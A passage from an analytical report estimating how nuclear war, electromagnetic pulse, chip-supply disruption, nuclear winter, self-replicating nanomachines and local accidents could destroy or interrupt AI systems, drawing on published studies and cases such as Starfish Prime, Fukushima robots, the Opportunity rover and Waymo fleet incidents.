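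*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability of one route to war, in which one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. The model combines estimates of how often serious false alarms occur, how likely officials are to take one for a real attack, and how likely leaders then are to launch. It also allows for periods of crisis, when leaders would more readily believe an alarm. The 90% range for the probability of such a war is about 0.02% to 7% a year.

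The top of that range is hard to reconcile with history, because at a constant 7% a year the two countries would have had only about a 3% chance of avoiding such a war over the past 50 years. But the model leaves out deliberate attacks, escalation from a conventional war and every other nuclear state, so the total rate for nuclear war must be higher than the rate for this one route.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 4.5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In an earlier tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute asked about a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth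 of humanity by 2100. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists on the chance of any nuclear attack in the following ten years, including one by terrorists. Their average answer was 29%.

| Estimate | Event | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record since 1945 | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | Below 3.7% |
| Lugar's survey | Any nuclear attack in the world | 3.4% |
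| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.02–7% |
| FRI 2024, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.22% |
| FRI 2024, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| FRI tournament, experts | At least a tenth of humanity dead | 0.11% |
| FRI tournament, superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity dead | 0.05% |

No attack occurred in the ten years after Lugar's survey, but that doesn't prove the specialists wrong, since their own estimate gave a 71% chance of no attack. The FRI figures are the most useful for computing because they concern large wars, and a single small weapon would hardly affect the world's data centres. If the FRI rates stayed constant, the chance of a war that killed 10 million people within a century would be 20% according to the experts and 5% according to the superforecasters. The forecasters had no past nuclear wars to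 learn from, so the true chance could easily fall outside that range.

### Blast, fire and fallout

A 100-kiloton weapon that explodes in the air destroys most ordinary buildings within about 3.2 km, an area of 32 square kilometres. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 3,900 deployed warheads in early 2025. If every warhead had this yield and no two blast areas overlapped, they would destroy most ordinary buildings across about 125,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of the world's land. Some warheads are larger and fires would spread further, but blast would still miss most places.

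Many data centres are near large cities, and the cluster in northern Virginia is next to Washington. An attacker might also aim at power stations, fuel depots and network hubs. A data centre that escaped the blast but lost grid power would run on its own fuel, which may last only 12 hours.

Fallout could keep technicians and fuel trucks away for much longer. It is worst when the fireball touches the ground and sucks up soil, which becomes radioactive and falls on a strip of land downwind. As a rule of thumb, the radiation level drops to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the level at a site is 10 sieverts an hour one hour after the explosion, anyone in the open would receive a fatal dose within an hour. The level would fall to 1 sievert an hour after seven hours, 0.1 after two days, 0.01 after two weeks and 0.001 after about 14 weeks.

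Even after two weeks, a technician who worked an eight-hour shift outdoors would receive about 0.08 sieverts, more than American rules allow a radiation worker in a year. People might accept that dose to restart a hospital but would be less likely to accept it for a chatbot. The servers would probably survive, because the building blocks some of the radiation and chips tolerate far more of it than people do. Fallout alone would therefore stop a model from running for a time but would not destroy it.

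### Chip factories as a war risk

War could also destroy the factories that make replacement chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, reported that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8%. The Taiwanese firm TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Most of the fast memory in AI processors comes from South Korea, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

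War is plausible in several of these places. China claims Taiwan, and South Korea has a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour. A war over either could stop most production of AI chips even if no nuclear weapons were used, because the factories need steady electricity, imported chemicals and visits from foreign engineers. A nuclear strike would also kill many engineers, whose unwritten knowledge would be harder to replace than anything else.

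Every existing copy of a model would survive the loss of a distant chip factory, and data centres would keep running on the chips they had. Judging by the Titan records, a shortage of new chips would reduce the number of AI systems long before it ended them. Their long-term survival would depend on someone rebuilding a chip industry within a few decades, possibly one that made older and slower designs.

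### Soot, harvests and solar power

Burning cities would put soot into the atmosphere. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. *Rapidly Expanding Nuclear Arsenals in Pakistan and India Portend Regional and Global Catastrophe* (Toon et al., 2019) simulated a war between India and Pakistan that sent up 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface fell by 20 to 35% and took more than ten years to recover.

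A data centre on solar power would lose roughly that share of its electricity. It could run fewer machines, so the direct effect on AI would be modest. The effect on harvests could matter much more, because the people who maintain the machines need food. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the second case, the world's crops would supply about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war.

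These numbers depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that very little soot rose high enough to affect the climate for long. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little fuel and let the fire burn for too short a time. No city has burned in a nuclear attack since 1945, so both sides rely on models and on observations of smoke from forest fires.

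### The three phases of an electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which has three phases. The explosion causes no blast or fallout on the ground.

The first phase, E1, peaks within a few billionths of a second. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules 20 to 40 km up. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit an intense radio pulse. On the ground, the pulse's electric field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. E1 could in principle induce up to 1,500 volts across a chip 3 cm wide, whereas a severe solar storm would induce less than a thousandth of a volt. Metal cases and building walls block much of the pulse, but power leads and network cables can carry it inside. E1 mainly threatens electronics, including the controls of generators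 and cooling systems.

E2 follows and lasts up to about a second. It resembles the pulse from a nearby lightning strike, and ordinary surge protectors can usually protect against it unless E1 has already broken them.

E3 can last for minutes. The explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly changing currents through long power lines and into transformers, much as a geomagnetic storm does. E3 has almost no direct effect on chips.

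E1 reaches only places in direct line of sight of the explosion. For an explosion at height h, the distance along the ground to the edge of that area is

d = R × arccos(R/(R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. An explosion at 30 km reaches about 620 km in every direction, and one at 400 km reaches about 2,200 km. The larger area could cover most of the United States, but it is only 3% of the Earth's surface. An attacker would need several such explosions to reach every continent, and at least 34 to cover the whole Earth.

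An electromagnetic pulse would not erase weights stored on magnetic tape. A pulse of 50,000 volts per metre has a magnetic field about three times as strong as the Earth's, and erasing a modern tape takes a field roughly a thousand times stronger than the pulse's. The pulse could still damage the machine that reads the tape.

### Starfish Prime

Most public evidence about EMP comes from tests in 1962. In the Starfish Prime test on 9 July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, around 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms went off and a telephone company's microwave link failed, but the power grid kept working. Electrons from the explosion remained trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and, over the following months, disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Such an explosion would therefore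 also endanger a data centre in orbit.

The mild effects in Hawaii are weak evidence that a modern grid would be safe. Vittitoe (1989) at Sandia National Laboratories calculated that the field over Honolulu reached about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the 50,000 that planners use as a worst case. Electronics in 1962 were also sturdier than today's, and island power lines are too short for E3 to drive much current through them. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan in October 1962, with a much smaller weapon, disabled a telephone line more than 500 km long and reportedly started a fire at a power station.

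### The dispute over grid damage

The US Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2001 to assess the danger. In *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), the commission warned that one high-altitude explosion could black out a large part of the country for months or longer. It said that E1 would damage the grid's electronic controls at thousands of sites, and that E3 would then overload large transformers. Utilities often wait a year or more for new transformers.

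The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, reached a much milder conclusion in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019). Over three years it exposed relays and other substation equipment to simulated pulses and modelled the whole American transmission grid. An E1 pulse of 25,000 volts per metre could damage or disrupt protective relays at about 5% of transmission line ends, and one of 50,000 volts per metre could do so at about 15%. E3 could cause a voltage collapse across several states but would destroy few large transformers. EPRI expected regional blackouts rather than a national one. If utilities first protected their equipment against E1, it expected recovery times similar to those of past large blackouts.

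The disagreement is partly about the strength of E3. The commission later recommended planning for a field of 85 volts per kilometre, which it derived partly from Soviet measurements. EPRI used considerably weaker fields from Los Alamos calculations. Outsiders can't easily judge between them, because much of the data on weapons and tests is secret. EPRI's funders would have to pay for any protection it recommended, and some members of the commission had spent years campaigning for that protection.

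EPRI's findings on relays and transformers are more convincing than the commission's broader warnings because EPRI published its equipment tests. But its study covered the transmission grid and left out power stations and customers' equipment, so it doesn't show whether a data centre's generators would start or its cooling pumps would run after a pulse. If they failed, the centre might stay offline for months even if the grid returned in days.

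### A regional and a global exchange

In a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, copies of a model in America, Europe or East Asia would survive and would still have electricity, chips and staff. They could run for as long as their countries stayed fed and orderly. If Toon and colleagues are right about the soot, the weights would still survive, but feeding people and keeping order might become difficult within a year or two, even in countries far from the fighting. If Reisner's team is right, any loss of sunlight would hardly affect AI systems elsewhere.

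A war between the United States and Russia, perhaps with China involved, would hit the places where most AI runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters, and China had 15%. Developers rarely publish where they keep their models' weights, but a model that a cloud company serves from Sydney or São Paulo must have at least a working copy there, and people all over the world have downloaded open-weight models. A secret model stored in only two American data centres could lose every copy on the first day.

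*Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) identifies Australia and New Zealand as two of the countries most likely to keep feeding their people. New Zealand gets most of its electricity from dams, which need no imported fuel. Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack. Data centres in either country could probably run a few copies of an AI system after a short interruption, if engineers kept the grid going and the government considered this a good use of electricity.

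A widely copied model would therefore be lost permanently only if the survivors lost the ability to run it and never regained it while any copy was still readable. Experts and superforecasters in the FRI tournament estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median expert gave 0.55% and the median superforecaster 0.074%, or about 0.007% and 0.001% a year. So few survivors could not maintain a power grid and a stock of working computers for long, so these figures give a rough minimum for the rate of permanent loss. The true rate is higher, because a larger population might also fail to rebuild.

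Three kinds of evidence would narrow these estimates. The cheapest would come from testing a complete data hall, with its generators, chillers and network equipment, in an EMP simulator at 50,000 volts per metre. If nearly all of it restarted without new parts, EPRI's milder view would hold for data centres as well as for transmission lines. If the generator controls failed, owners could shield them or store spares in metal boxes. Developers could also tell an independent auditor which countries hold their weights and compatible chips, which would show how many models depend on one or two likely targets. The amount of soot is harder to estimate, because researchers would need to measure how high smoke rises from large fires in dense modern buildings, and they have very few such fires to study.

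## Self-replicating machines and nanotechnology

A machine that could copy itself might start in one laboratory and eventually reach every data centre in the world, whereas a nuclear weapon does most of its damage once and within a limited distance. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry back to 1972, when the physicist Freeman Dyson said in a lecture that he expected people to learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century.

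The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell that builds objects by putting atoms or small groups of atoms in place. Given energy, raw materials and the right instructions, an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough machines of this kind that could feed on living things could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

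### How fast copies could multiply

If a machine takes a time τ to copy itself, and every copy does the same, the number of machines after a time t is

N(t) = 2^(t/τ).

Drexler, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, describes a replicator of about a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly as fast as bacteria in good conditions. One replicator would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. If the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, the copies would together weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and 5 trillion tonnes, about as much as all life on Earth, after 30 hours.

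Bacteria never get that far because they run out of food and space. Machines would face limits too.

### Travel, scarce elements and energy

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how much these limits would slow replicators that eat living matter. The smallest replicator Freitas considers plausible has 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. Its descendants could consume the world's living matter in two to three hours if nothing slowed them down.

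Travel time is the easiest limit to overcome. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about 30 days to cover the world from a single starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones.

Scarce elements would slow copying. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8% of the designs Freitas examined but only 0.2% of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times longer, from 100 seconds to more than an hour, though the delay would be shorter for designs that needed less of it.

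Replicators also need energy, and living matter is a good source of it. Plants and animals on land hold about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what visible sunlight delivers in eight hours. Ordinary rock holds very little usable energy, mostly because it has already reacted with oxygen, so replicators could not consume the Earth's crust.

### Waste heat

Heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules (MJ), about five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the Earth warmed by 4°C, it would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it does now. Replicators that kept the warming to 4°C would therefore need at least

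t = (mass of replicators × heat per kilogram) / 10^16 watts.

For 5 trillion tonnes of replicators, this gives about 20 months, Freitas's best-known result. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, which would make them easier to detect. His estimate falls to seven months at about 19°C of warming.

The 20-month figure is too long even on Freitas's assumptions. He calculates elsewhere in the paper that living matter contains only enough carbon for replicators weighing 23% as much as that matter. The heat from building this smaller mass would take about four and a half months to escape.

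In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, Finney (2000) objects to the 100 MJ figure. Drexler meant it for designs in which saving energy isn't a priority, but anyone building replicators to escape detection would want them to waste as little energy as possible. Plants already achieve 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thinks 0.1 MJ is possible in theory. The table gives the minimum time at 4°C of warming for each of these values and for Finney's proposed 10 MJ.

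| Heat released per kilogram built | Replicators weigh as much as all living matter | Replicators limited by available carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4.5 months |
| 38 MJ | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours |

The most wasteful design might run out of fuel before it finished, unless it also used sunlight. Burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules, slightly less than this design would need to reach even the carbon-limited mass. Heat would hardly limit the most efficient design.

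### Whether anyone could stop them

Freitas thinks the heat from replicators would give defenders enough warning, and he recommends using satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. Replicators slow enough to stay cool would need many years to do their damage, and plants might regrow as fast as they were eaten. He also argues that defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare beforehand, they wouldn't have to copy themselves during the fight, and it is easier to break a complex machine than to build one.

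Finney replies that the replicators would be easy to detect, since people would notice cities disappearing long before they noticed 4°C of warming, but much harder to stop. Freitas's example of a worldwide defence uses 10^21 microscopic monitors to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney points out that this would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attackers in Freitas's calculation are less efficient than grass. Several months' warning would be of little use if the monitors had not yet been invented.

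Freitas and Merkle mention that the computer scientist Bill Joy thought a shield against replicators too dangerous to deploy. If its monitors misidentified ordinary circuits as replicators, they could destroy computers worldwide at once.

### Accident or weapon

Drexler's early warning was partly about accidents, but he later changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that runaway replication would take a deliberate and difficult engineering effort. A replicator that survives outdoors has to find its own food, digest many materials and carry its own instructions, while a factory that builds with molecules needs none of these abilities and doesn't have to copy itself. Phoenix and Drexler worry that talk of grey goo draws attention away from deliberate abuse of the technology, including new weapons.

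Bostrom also considers malice a greater danger than accidents. He ranks deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden events that could cause human extinction, ahead of nuclear war, and ranks accidents with nanotechnology sixth. He offers this order only as a basis for discussion. Engineers could prevent accidents, for instance by making replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature. But he adds that an arms race could lead states to deploy versions without such safeguards, and that an accident with one of these weapons would be much more likely than an accident in a careful factory.

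### What replicators would do to computers

A chip contains little that a carbon-eating replicator could use. Data centres consist mostly of concrete, steel, copper, aluminium and silicon. Their carbon is in the diesel for the generators and in plastics, such as circuit-board resin and cable insulation.

Those plastics could still be a weak point. Freitas suggests that the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that eat one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber, road tar, polyester or the insulation on electrical wiring. Losing the insulation could stop a data centre without damaging any chips, because bare wires that touch cause short circuits and fires. Magnetic tape is polyester film with a thin magnetic coating, so a device that ate polyester could destroy backups that would survive a blackout or an electromagnetic pulse.

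Replicators could also be made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other elements common in rock. Freitas calculates that they would grow slowly on bare ground because they would depend on sunlight. Even if they covered all the world's land, they would need about 2.6 years to reach the mass of all living things. The refined materials in a data centre hold more energy than rock. Aluminium and pure silicon each release more than 30 MJ per kilogram when they react with oxygen, compared with 19 for wood, though copper releases only about 2.5. But data centres are small and far apart, and nobody knows whether a microscopic machine could break down solid metal fast enough to spread.

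Replicators could stop computers without touching them. Freitas considers airborne, solar-powered replicators that multiply until their combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth's surface. If they didn't have to spread from one place, this would take about two days, and defenders would have only three and a half hours between 1% of that area and all of it. About 37% of direct sunlight would still get through, because randomly scattered particles overlap, although Freitas assumes total darkness. The loss of sunlight would be larger than in the nuclear war simulations mentioned earlier, so solar power and harvests would suffer more.

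Today's AI systems would not outlast the biosphere for long, because they depend on people. A self-sufficient AI could survive without the biosphere, but a replicator that attacked insulation would still threaten it.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a biological replicator called mirror bacteria. The building blocks of proteins and DNA can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria, made from the opposite forms, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Nobody has made them, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence shows that mirror life would be safe.

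Mirror bacteria would endanger organisms but not circuits, which have no tissue to infect. They could harm today's AI systems only indirectly, by harming people and their crops, and would pose little danger to a self-sufficient AI.

### How far the technology has come

Drexler's machines would require atomically precise manufacturing, which means building large objects under programmed control with each atom in its intended place. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that carbon nanotubes, shapes folded from DNA and microscopes that can move single atoms are all nanotechnology, but do not meet this definition because they cannot build large structures to order. For example, Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, uses such a microscope to place phosphorus atoms in experimental quantum processors, but people have to build and run the microscope, and it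 cannot build another one. As of 2026, no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a machine that manufactures large objects atom by atom, let alone one that also copies itself and forages for materials.

Some scientists doubt that anyone will ever build an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too large to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers don't need fingers, since living cells already build complex molecules without them. But cells work in water and with a limited range of materials, so they don't prove that Drexler's much more general machines are possible.

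### Why the probability estimates give no hazard rate

The best-known estimates come from an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the same survey that produced the 19% estimate for human extinction by 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers. Participants gave a 5% chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 0.5% chance that a nanotechnology accident would. They gave a 25% chance that such weapons would kill at least a million people by then and a 5% chance that an accident would.

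A 5% risk spread evenly over 92 years is about 0.06% a year, but the annual risk is zero until someone builds a dangerous replicator. If that happened in 2070, the same 5% would imply about 0.17% a year for the remaining 30 years. The 5% also combines the chance that the technology will ever exist with the chance that it will then destroy humanity. One person could reach 5% by estimating these chances at 50% and 10%, and another by estimating them at 10% and 50%, but they would disagree by a factor of five about how dangerous the technology would be once it existed.

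The survey also asked about danger to people rather than to machines. A replicator that consumed cable insulation could ruin computers without causing human extinction, while one that consumed only living things could kill everyone and leave a self-sufficient AI unharmed. The zero-event rule, which gives an upper bound of 3/T, doesn't help either. The world has no experience with such machines, so T is zero and the bound is infinite.

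### Whether advanced AI would help the attacker or the defender

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that nanotechnology is among the new dangers this might bring. They expect AI to speed up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Nanotechnology needs both, because an AI could test millions of designs in simulation, but someone would still have to build prototype assemblers and find out why they failed. An AI might also want such machines for its own use, if Cotra is right that they could replace ordinary robots.

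The same AI could design defences. Freitas and Merkle think effective defences are feasible but would take significant effort, which AI could supply. They oppose a general ban on research because they expect it to fail and to slow responsible groups more than others. Bostrom, however, thinks a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, which would leave the world vulnerable for some time.

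AI might shorten that time. Suppose a defence would normally arrive ten years after the first weapon, with five years for research and five for building and installing it worldwide. If AI made the research ten times faster but didn't speed up the building and installation, the gap would shrink to five and a half years. The gap would also begin sooner, perhaps while AI systems still depended on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions and institutions to lag behind in this way.

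An AI could not change how quickly the Earth loses heat, so the physical limits on replicators would remain, but it might design more efficient replicators. Cutting the waste heat from 100 to 10 MJ per kilogram would reduce the time for a carbon-limited attack at 4°C of warming from four and a half months to two weeks. Defenders could hardly build and distribute a worldwide defence in that time, so they would need it in place before the attack began.

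## Hazards to robots and vehicles

Many dangers to a robot or driverless car are too small and local to threaten a model with copies in several data centres. A gap in the floor can trap a robot, radiation can ruin its camera, and a few people with matches can burn it. Such losses have already happened, unlike attacks by self-replicating machines.

An accident that destroys a robot's body also destroys any memory the robot has not yet transmitted. The model that controls it usually survives on other robots or on the maker's servers.

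### Robots inside the Fukushima reactors

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan melted down in March 2011. The radiation inside is too strong for people to work there, so engineers send in robots and steer them from outside.

The first two robots entered the Unit 1 reactor's containment vessel in April 2015, according to IRID's *Survey Device (Shape-changing Robot) Deployed to Inspect Interior of Primary Containment Vessel* (2015). One got stuck in a gap in the floor on its first day. The other worked over six days, and the team then parked it where it wouldn't block later surveys. The radiation was below 10 sieverts an hour. The robot's camera could withstand 1,000 sieverts in total, or about four days at 10 sieverts an hour.

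Unit 2 was far more radioactive. In February 2017 the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent in a robot to clear deposits from a rail that a later robot would use. TEPCO had designed it to withstand 100 sieverts an hour for ten hours, again 1,000 sieverts in total (TEPCO, 2017). The level reached about 650 sieverts an hour, and the camera went dark after about two hours. At that level the robot would have received 1,000 sieverts in just over an hour and a half, so the camera lasted roughly as long as its design implied. TEPCO retrieved the robot after it had cleared a fifth of the planned area.

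The later robot, nicknamed Scorpion, entered the containment vessel the same month. One of its crawler belts jammed about three metres from the area beneath the reactor, and TEPCO disconnected its cable and left it there, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. The radiation where it stopped was about 210 sieverts an hour, according to World Nuclear News' *Survey under way of Fukushima Daiichi 1 vessel*.

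Of these four robots, two lost the ability to move and one lost its camera. Three of the robots are still inside the reactors, but the operators kept the images and readings they had received. People safely outside did most of the work that a controlling model would do in an autonomous robot.

### The Opportunity rover

NASA's Opportunity rover landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and worked for more than 14 years. In June 2018 a dust storm cut the energy from the solar panels that powered it from about 645 watt-hours a day to 22 in little more than a week (Rayl, 2018, *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report*). That was almost 100 watt-hours below what engineers thought the rover needed to survive.

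The rover had survived a storm in 2007, but the dust above it was much thicker in 2018. NASA JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) gives the dust's opacity, τ, as about 5.5 in 2007 and 10.8 in 2018. With the Sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−τ), so about 1 part in 245 would have got through in 2007 and 1 in 49,000 in 2018. The panels still produced some power because scattered light also reaches the ground.

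The power supply therefore failed first. The rover sent its last signal on 10 June, and engineers assumed that it had then switched off everything except a clock, which would wake the computer periodically to check the batteries. From their calculations, they expected the rover to stay warm enough to restart when the sky cleared, but it never restarted. They sent more than a thousand commands over eight months before giving up in February 2019, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019). Nobody has been able to examine the rover to find out why it didn't restart.

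Very little of Opportunity's data can have been lost, because by the time of the storm the rover had to send its data to Earth every day. It had trouble with its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, so engineers began to run it without flash in 2014. NASA JPL's *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now* (2014) explains that the rover then held each day's data in memory that went blank when it powered down, so it had to transmit the data before its nightly sleep. It lost the use of its flash memory in 2015. Over its lifetime, the rover returned more than 217,000 images.

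Opportunity's twin, Spirit, worked for six years before it also stopped transmitting, probably because of the cold. Two losses in about 20 rover-years imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year, though two cases are very little evidence for a rate. The planned 90 days would have been a far worse guide to the rovers' lifespan, because engineers chose it as a minimum.

### Driverless taxis burned in Los Angeles

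On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles smashed the windows and slashed the tyres of a row of parked driverless taxis, then set the cars on fire, according to TIME (2025). The taxis belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reported five burnt cars, while a Waymo representative told Fortune (2025) that at least six had been damaged.

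The slashed tyres would have stopped the cars, but a workshop could have replaced the tyres. The fires did permanent damage because they spread to the batteries. In a lithium-ion battery, one overheating cell can make the cells next to it overheat too, a process known as thermal runaway. Temperatures passed 1,000°C and much of each car vaporised, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Any recordings the cars had not yet sent to Waymo would have burned too.

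The software that drove the cars survived in the rest of the fleet. Waymo told 404 Media (2025) that it was still operating elsewhere in Los Angeles and had temporarily stopped its cars from driving into downtown. It could do this within hours because the threat was confined to one district. But the cars that were attacked had been parked in a row, so a crowd that reached one could reach them all.

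### Batteries, wear and repair

Robots also stop without any disaster, most often because the battery runs down. The Chinese maker Unitree advertises about two hours per charge for its small G1 humanoid, and in 2025 the American company Figure claimed five hours for its Figure 03. UBTech, another Chinese maker, claims its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. If that works reliably, battery life matters much less, as long as charged spares are available.

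Batteries also wear out, though sometimes slowly. The rover Opportunity's batteries still had about 85% of their capacity after 5,000 charges, according to Rayl. A humanoid robot that charged four times a day would reach 5,000 charges in about three and a half years, but it would probably drain its battery further and faster between charges than the rover did.

Makers of humanoids publish less about breakdowns. Figure reported in 2025 that its earlier model had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, and that the forearm was the part that failed most. Factory arms are a more mature technology. Manuals for many arms from the Japanese maker FANUC call for new gearbox grease every three years or 11,520 operating hours, but this maintenance schedule doesn't show how often the arms fail.

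Manufacturers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures, which is easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 robots each run for 1,000 hours and 20 failures occur. The mean time between failures is a million hours divided by 20, or 50,000 hours, which is nearly six years. Yet none has run for more than six weeks, so the figure doesn't show how often they will fail once their joints start to wear out. This matters for the dispute between Cotra and Lee over self-sufficient AI, because Lee's forecast depends partly on how often robots will need repair.

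### The same robot with and without a backup

Two identical robots might each have a 5% chance of being destroyed in any year. One keeps its memory only in its body, while the other sends a full copy to another site every day. Both bodies have the same hazard rate, −ln(0.95), or about 5.1% a year, because a backup does not prevent a fire or a fall.

| | No backup | Daily backup |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime of the body | 19.5 years | 19.5 years |
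| Chance that the body lasts ten years | 60% | 60% |
| Average memory lost if the body is destroyed within ten years | 4.6 years | 12 hours |
| Expected loss over ten years, counting the chance of no accident | 1.8 years | 4.8 hours |

The average loss with daily backups is 12 hours because an accident is equally likely at any time between backups. Hourly backups would cut it to 30 minutes.

These figures assume that the backup always survives. If the owner keeps it in the building where the robot works, and one in five of the events that destroy the robot also destroys the backup, the expected memory loss over ten years rises from 4.8 hours to more than four months. A disaster could also cut the network before it destroys the robot. If it does so three days before, the robot loses at least three days of memory.

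Even a perfect backup may need some adjustment to work well in a new body. A robot that has learned to compensate for a worn elbow would have to learn how the new elbow moves. On the stricter view, which counts a restored copy as a new system, the backup saves only the original robot's memory.

### Driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco

In the other three cases, something damaged the machines or deprived them of power, but a fleet can also stop while nearly all its robots still work. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

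Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This worked well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

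The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing. Such a system can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose all 70 were on duty, all 829 cars were in the area at once, and each request took an assistant one minute. If each car drove for 15 minutes between requests, about 52 assistants would be busy at a time and cars would hardly wait. If each car drove for only five minutes, it would wait nearly six minutes for help every time.

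The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area during those 11 hours. Waymo points out that some were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers retrieved it by hand. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

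Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". After the city lost power, the first problem was a shortage of human attention for the cars. Waymo resumed service in most areas the next day, so the episode only interrupted the fleet's operation.

### When a whole fleet fails together

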